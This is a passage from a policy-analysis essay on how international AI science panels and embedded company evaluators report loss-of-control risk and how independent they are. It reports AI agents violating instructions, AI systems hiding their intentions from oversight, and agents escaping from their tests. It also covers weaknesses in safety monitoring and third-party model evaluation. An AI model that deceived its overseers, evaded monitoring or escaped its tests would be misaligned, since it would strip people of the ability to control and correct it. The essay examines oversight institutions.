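| | Who sets the questions | Who approves the text | Who supports the work | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, starting from experts' outlines | Governments, line by line for the summary | Member governments | Governments that refuse to approve the summary |
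| International AI Safety Report | Its writers, on a subject governments chose | Its chair and writers | Britain, which provided the secretariat | Its sponsors, by letting it lapse |
| UN panel | The panel, within limits set by the General Assembly | The panel, by broad consensus | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a private funder | No outside body, though members' terms last three years |

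Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientific panel at the UN, fearing that it might dilute the discussion of AI risks and still fail to win the political acceptance that governments' involvement brings. The second fear has some support, since the UN appointed the panel despite strong American opposition (Desmarais 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). The panel's first report is a test of whether it dilutes the discussion of AI risks.

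### What the reports tell governments about loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had full editorial control from the start. The countries that nominated advisers could not block the text, but they could comment and dissent. Ireland's representative did so in 2024, complaining that the tone of the interim version was "excessively negative".

The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control, but wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition still concluded that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but said they were getting better at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. A minister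 who read either edition would have learned that the danger was in dispute and that some serious people expected it.

Connor Leahy complained that Bengio had left the largest risks out of a short update published in October 2025, between the two full editions. He was wrong if he meant that the update ignored the problem of control, because its summary said that AI's new capabilities posed new challenges for "monitoring and controllability". He had a better case that it played the problem down, since "controllability" is an engineering term that a minister could easily read without thinking of a catastrophe. But the update was only meant to cover areas with substantial new evidence, and the full editions discussed the risk under its usual name.

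The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addressed loss of control in its preliminary report of July 2026 without the dilution that Pouget and colleagues feared, even though it had about three months to write the report and needed broad agreement among 40 people. The executive summary states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking", and that there is growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. Loss of control comes first in the chapter on agents. The panel warns there that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot reliably detect a system that hides its intentions. It adds that using AI to build better AI makes loss of control more likely.

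The UN panel is less informative about how likely loss of control is. It gives no probability and, unlike the 2025 International AI Safety Report, doesn't explain that experts disagree widely. Its examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs and the use of AI to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. The panel may simply have chosen other examples, but a reader could take the omission to mean that scientists know more about the risk than they do.

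The panel's co-chairs used stronger language than its report. In the UN press release (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm as AI grows more capable, whether the AI acts by itself or somebody misuses it. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, called the risks too high for societies, for security and for "our species". The report refers to catastrophic outcomes but does not mention human extinction. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they can agree on a cautious text and still say more elsewhere. This only helps officials who also listen to what members say outside the report.

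The minister's adviser could quote the UN panel to show that her worry is not eccentric, though her one-in-twenty estimate would still be her own. She shouldn't present the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report for several of its main points, including its account of how AI can diverge from human goals.

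### Too much catastrophe, or too little

Leahy thought one of Bengio's reports had too little on catastrophe, but other critics thought the UN panel's report had too much. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel's report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covers inequality and the harms of existing systems much more thinly. They note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Virginia Dignum has held a similar view for years. She was one of the two academics who threatened to leave the European expert group in the dispute over long-term risks.

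The text gives only weak support to the charge of thin treatment. Only two of its seven chapters on particular domains discuss losing control of AI, and it has much more on health, schools, jobs, deepfakes, children's safety and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. The critics have a better case about method, because the panel does not explain how it chose or ranked its subjects. Readers therefore can't tell whether a risk is prominent because the evidence is strong or because certain members care about it.

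Tucker and colleagues also want to know about the members' interests. According to the UN's *FAQ*, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But the panel's report contains no such declarations, and it names the donors without giving amounts or conditions. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Other scientific bodies vary in how much they reveal. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues say plainly that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. (The website that published their critique, Tech Policy Press, has also received money from the Omidyar Network, and disclosed this below the article.)

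Their main remedies are to publish summaries of the panel's meetings, explain what happens when members disagree, and present competing views side by side. Such records would help with both complaints, since Leahy could find out whether Bengio had held back or his colleagues had overruled him, and Dignum could find out who had argued for emphasizing catastrophic risk. But members might speak less freely if governments and employers could read what they said. A panel could reduce this problem by recording the arguments without names.

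Unlike the behavioural scientists who advised SAGE, the UN panel can publish a brief on any non-military subject it considers urgent. This freedom has already proved useful, because it let the panel publish a brief on loss of control after OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests. The panel has also offered to take on tasks that governments set, which could make its work more relevant as long as those tasks don't replace the subjects it would have chosen.

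It is too early to tell how much governments listen to the panel. Andy Burnham credited the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies for his concern about AI building its own successors. This fits Pouget's view that independent scientists have less influence than advisers inside government, but it is only one prime minister's account, and the panel was less than a year old at the time.

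### Evaluators inside AI companies

Neither international report can establish what an unreleased model can do. The UN panel objects that companies largely design their own safety tests and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. But the panel itself relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, as Tucker and colleagues point out. Outside evaluators can get better evidence by working inside the companies, but they need the companies' permission.

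METR, the evaluator that Joe Benton joined when he left Anthropic, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also let it see the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. This is a useful rule for any adviser who has to keep secrets, because readers can learn whether the material they can't see would have changed the conclusions.

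METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) then published both its original review and a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. An appendix explains how the two differ, so readers can check whether METR softened its criticism.

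Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced that six METR staff would have much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. The comparison with banks overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for regulators with legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR has no such power over Anthropic.

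In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could do more harm than a redaction. If an assessor finds a serious fault two weeks before OpenAI releases a model and agrees to wait a month, the public will learn of it about two weeks after the release. The assessor can refuse, since OpenAI can only ask, but she may worry that she would then lose the next agreement. An assessor who may study only certain questions could also find nothing wrong with her part of the company and be unable to examine the rest.

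A review METR published on 20 October 2026 is the best evidence that an evaluator can have access to a company and still criticise it. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A company with a veto might well have blocked the review's publication.

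But METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Independence will be harder to maintain when an evaluator concludes that a company's new model is too dangerous to release and the company has billions of dollars at stake. The review also appeared only five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so it probably shows little about how METR will write after a year of working alongside Anthropic's employees. Its staff could come to share the company's assumptions, as staff at the AI Security Institute or any other close adviser might.

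Secrecy limited the review too. METR saw some examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell the public that it was more worried, but the public couldn't check the examples to see whether METR was right. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the same material and publish its own opinion. METR would be a poor choice to check its own work at another company, but it is already one of the four assessors at OpenAI.

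The minister's adviser has no access to Anthropic's models, but she can use METR's findings. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough harm, it could rise as they improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards get no worse. She could tell the minister this in the same memo as the reporting rule, and suggest he ask for a new assessment before each major release.
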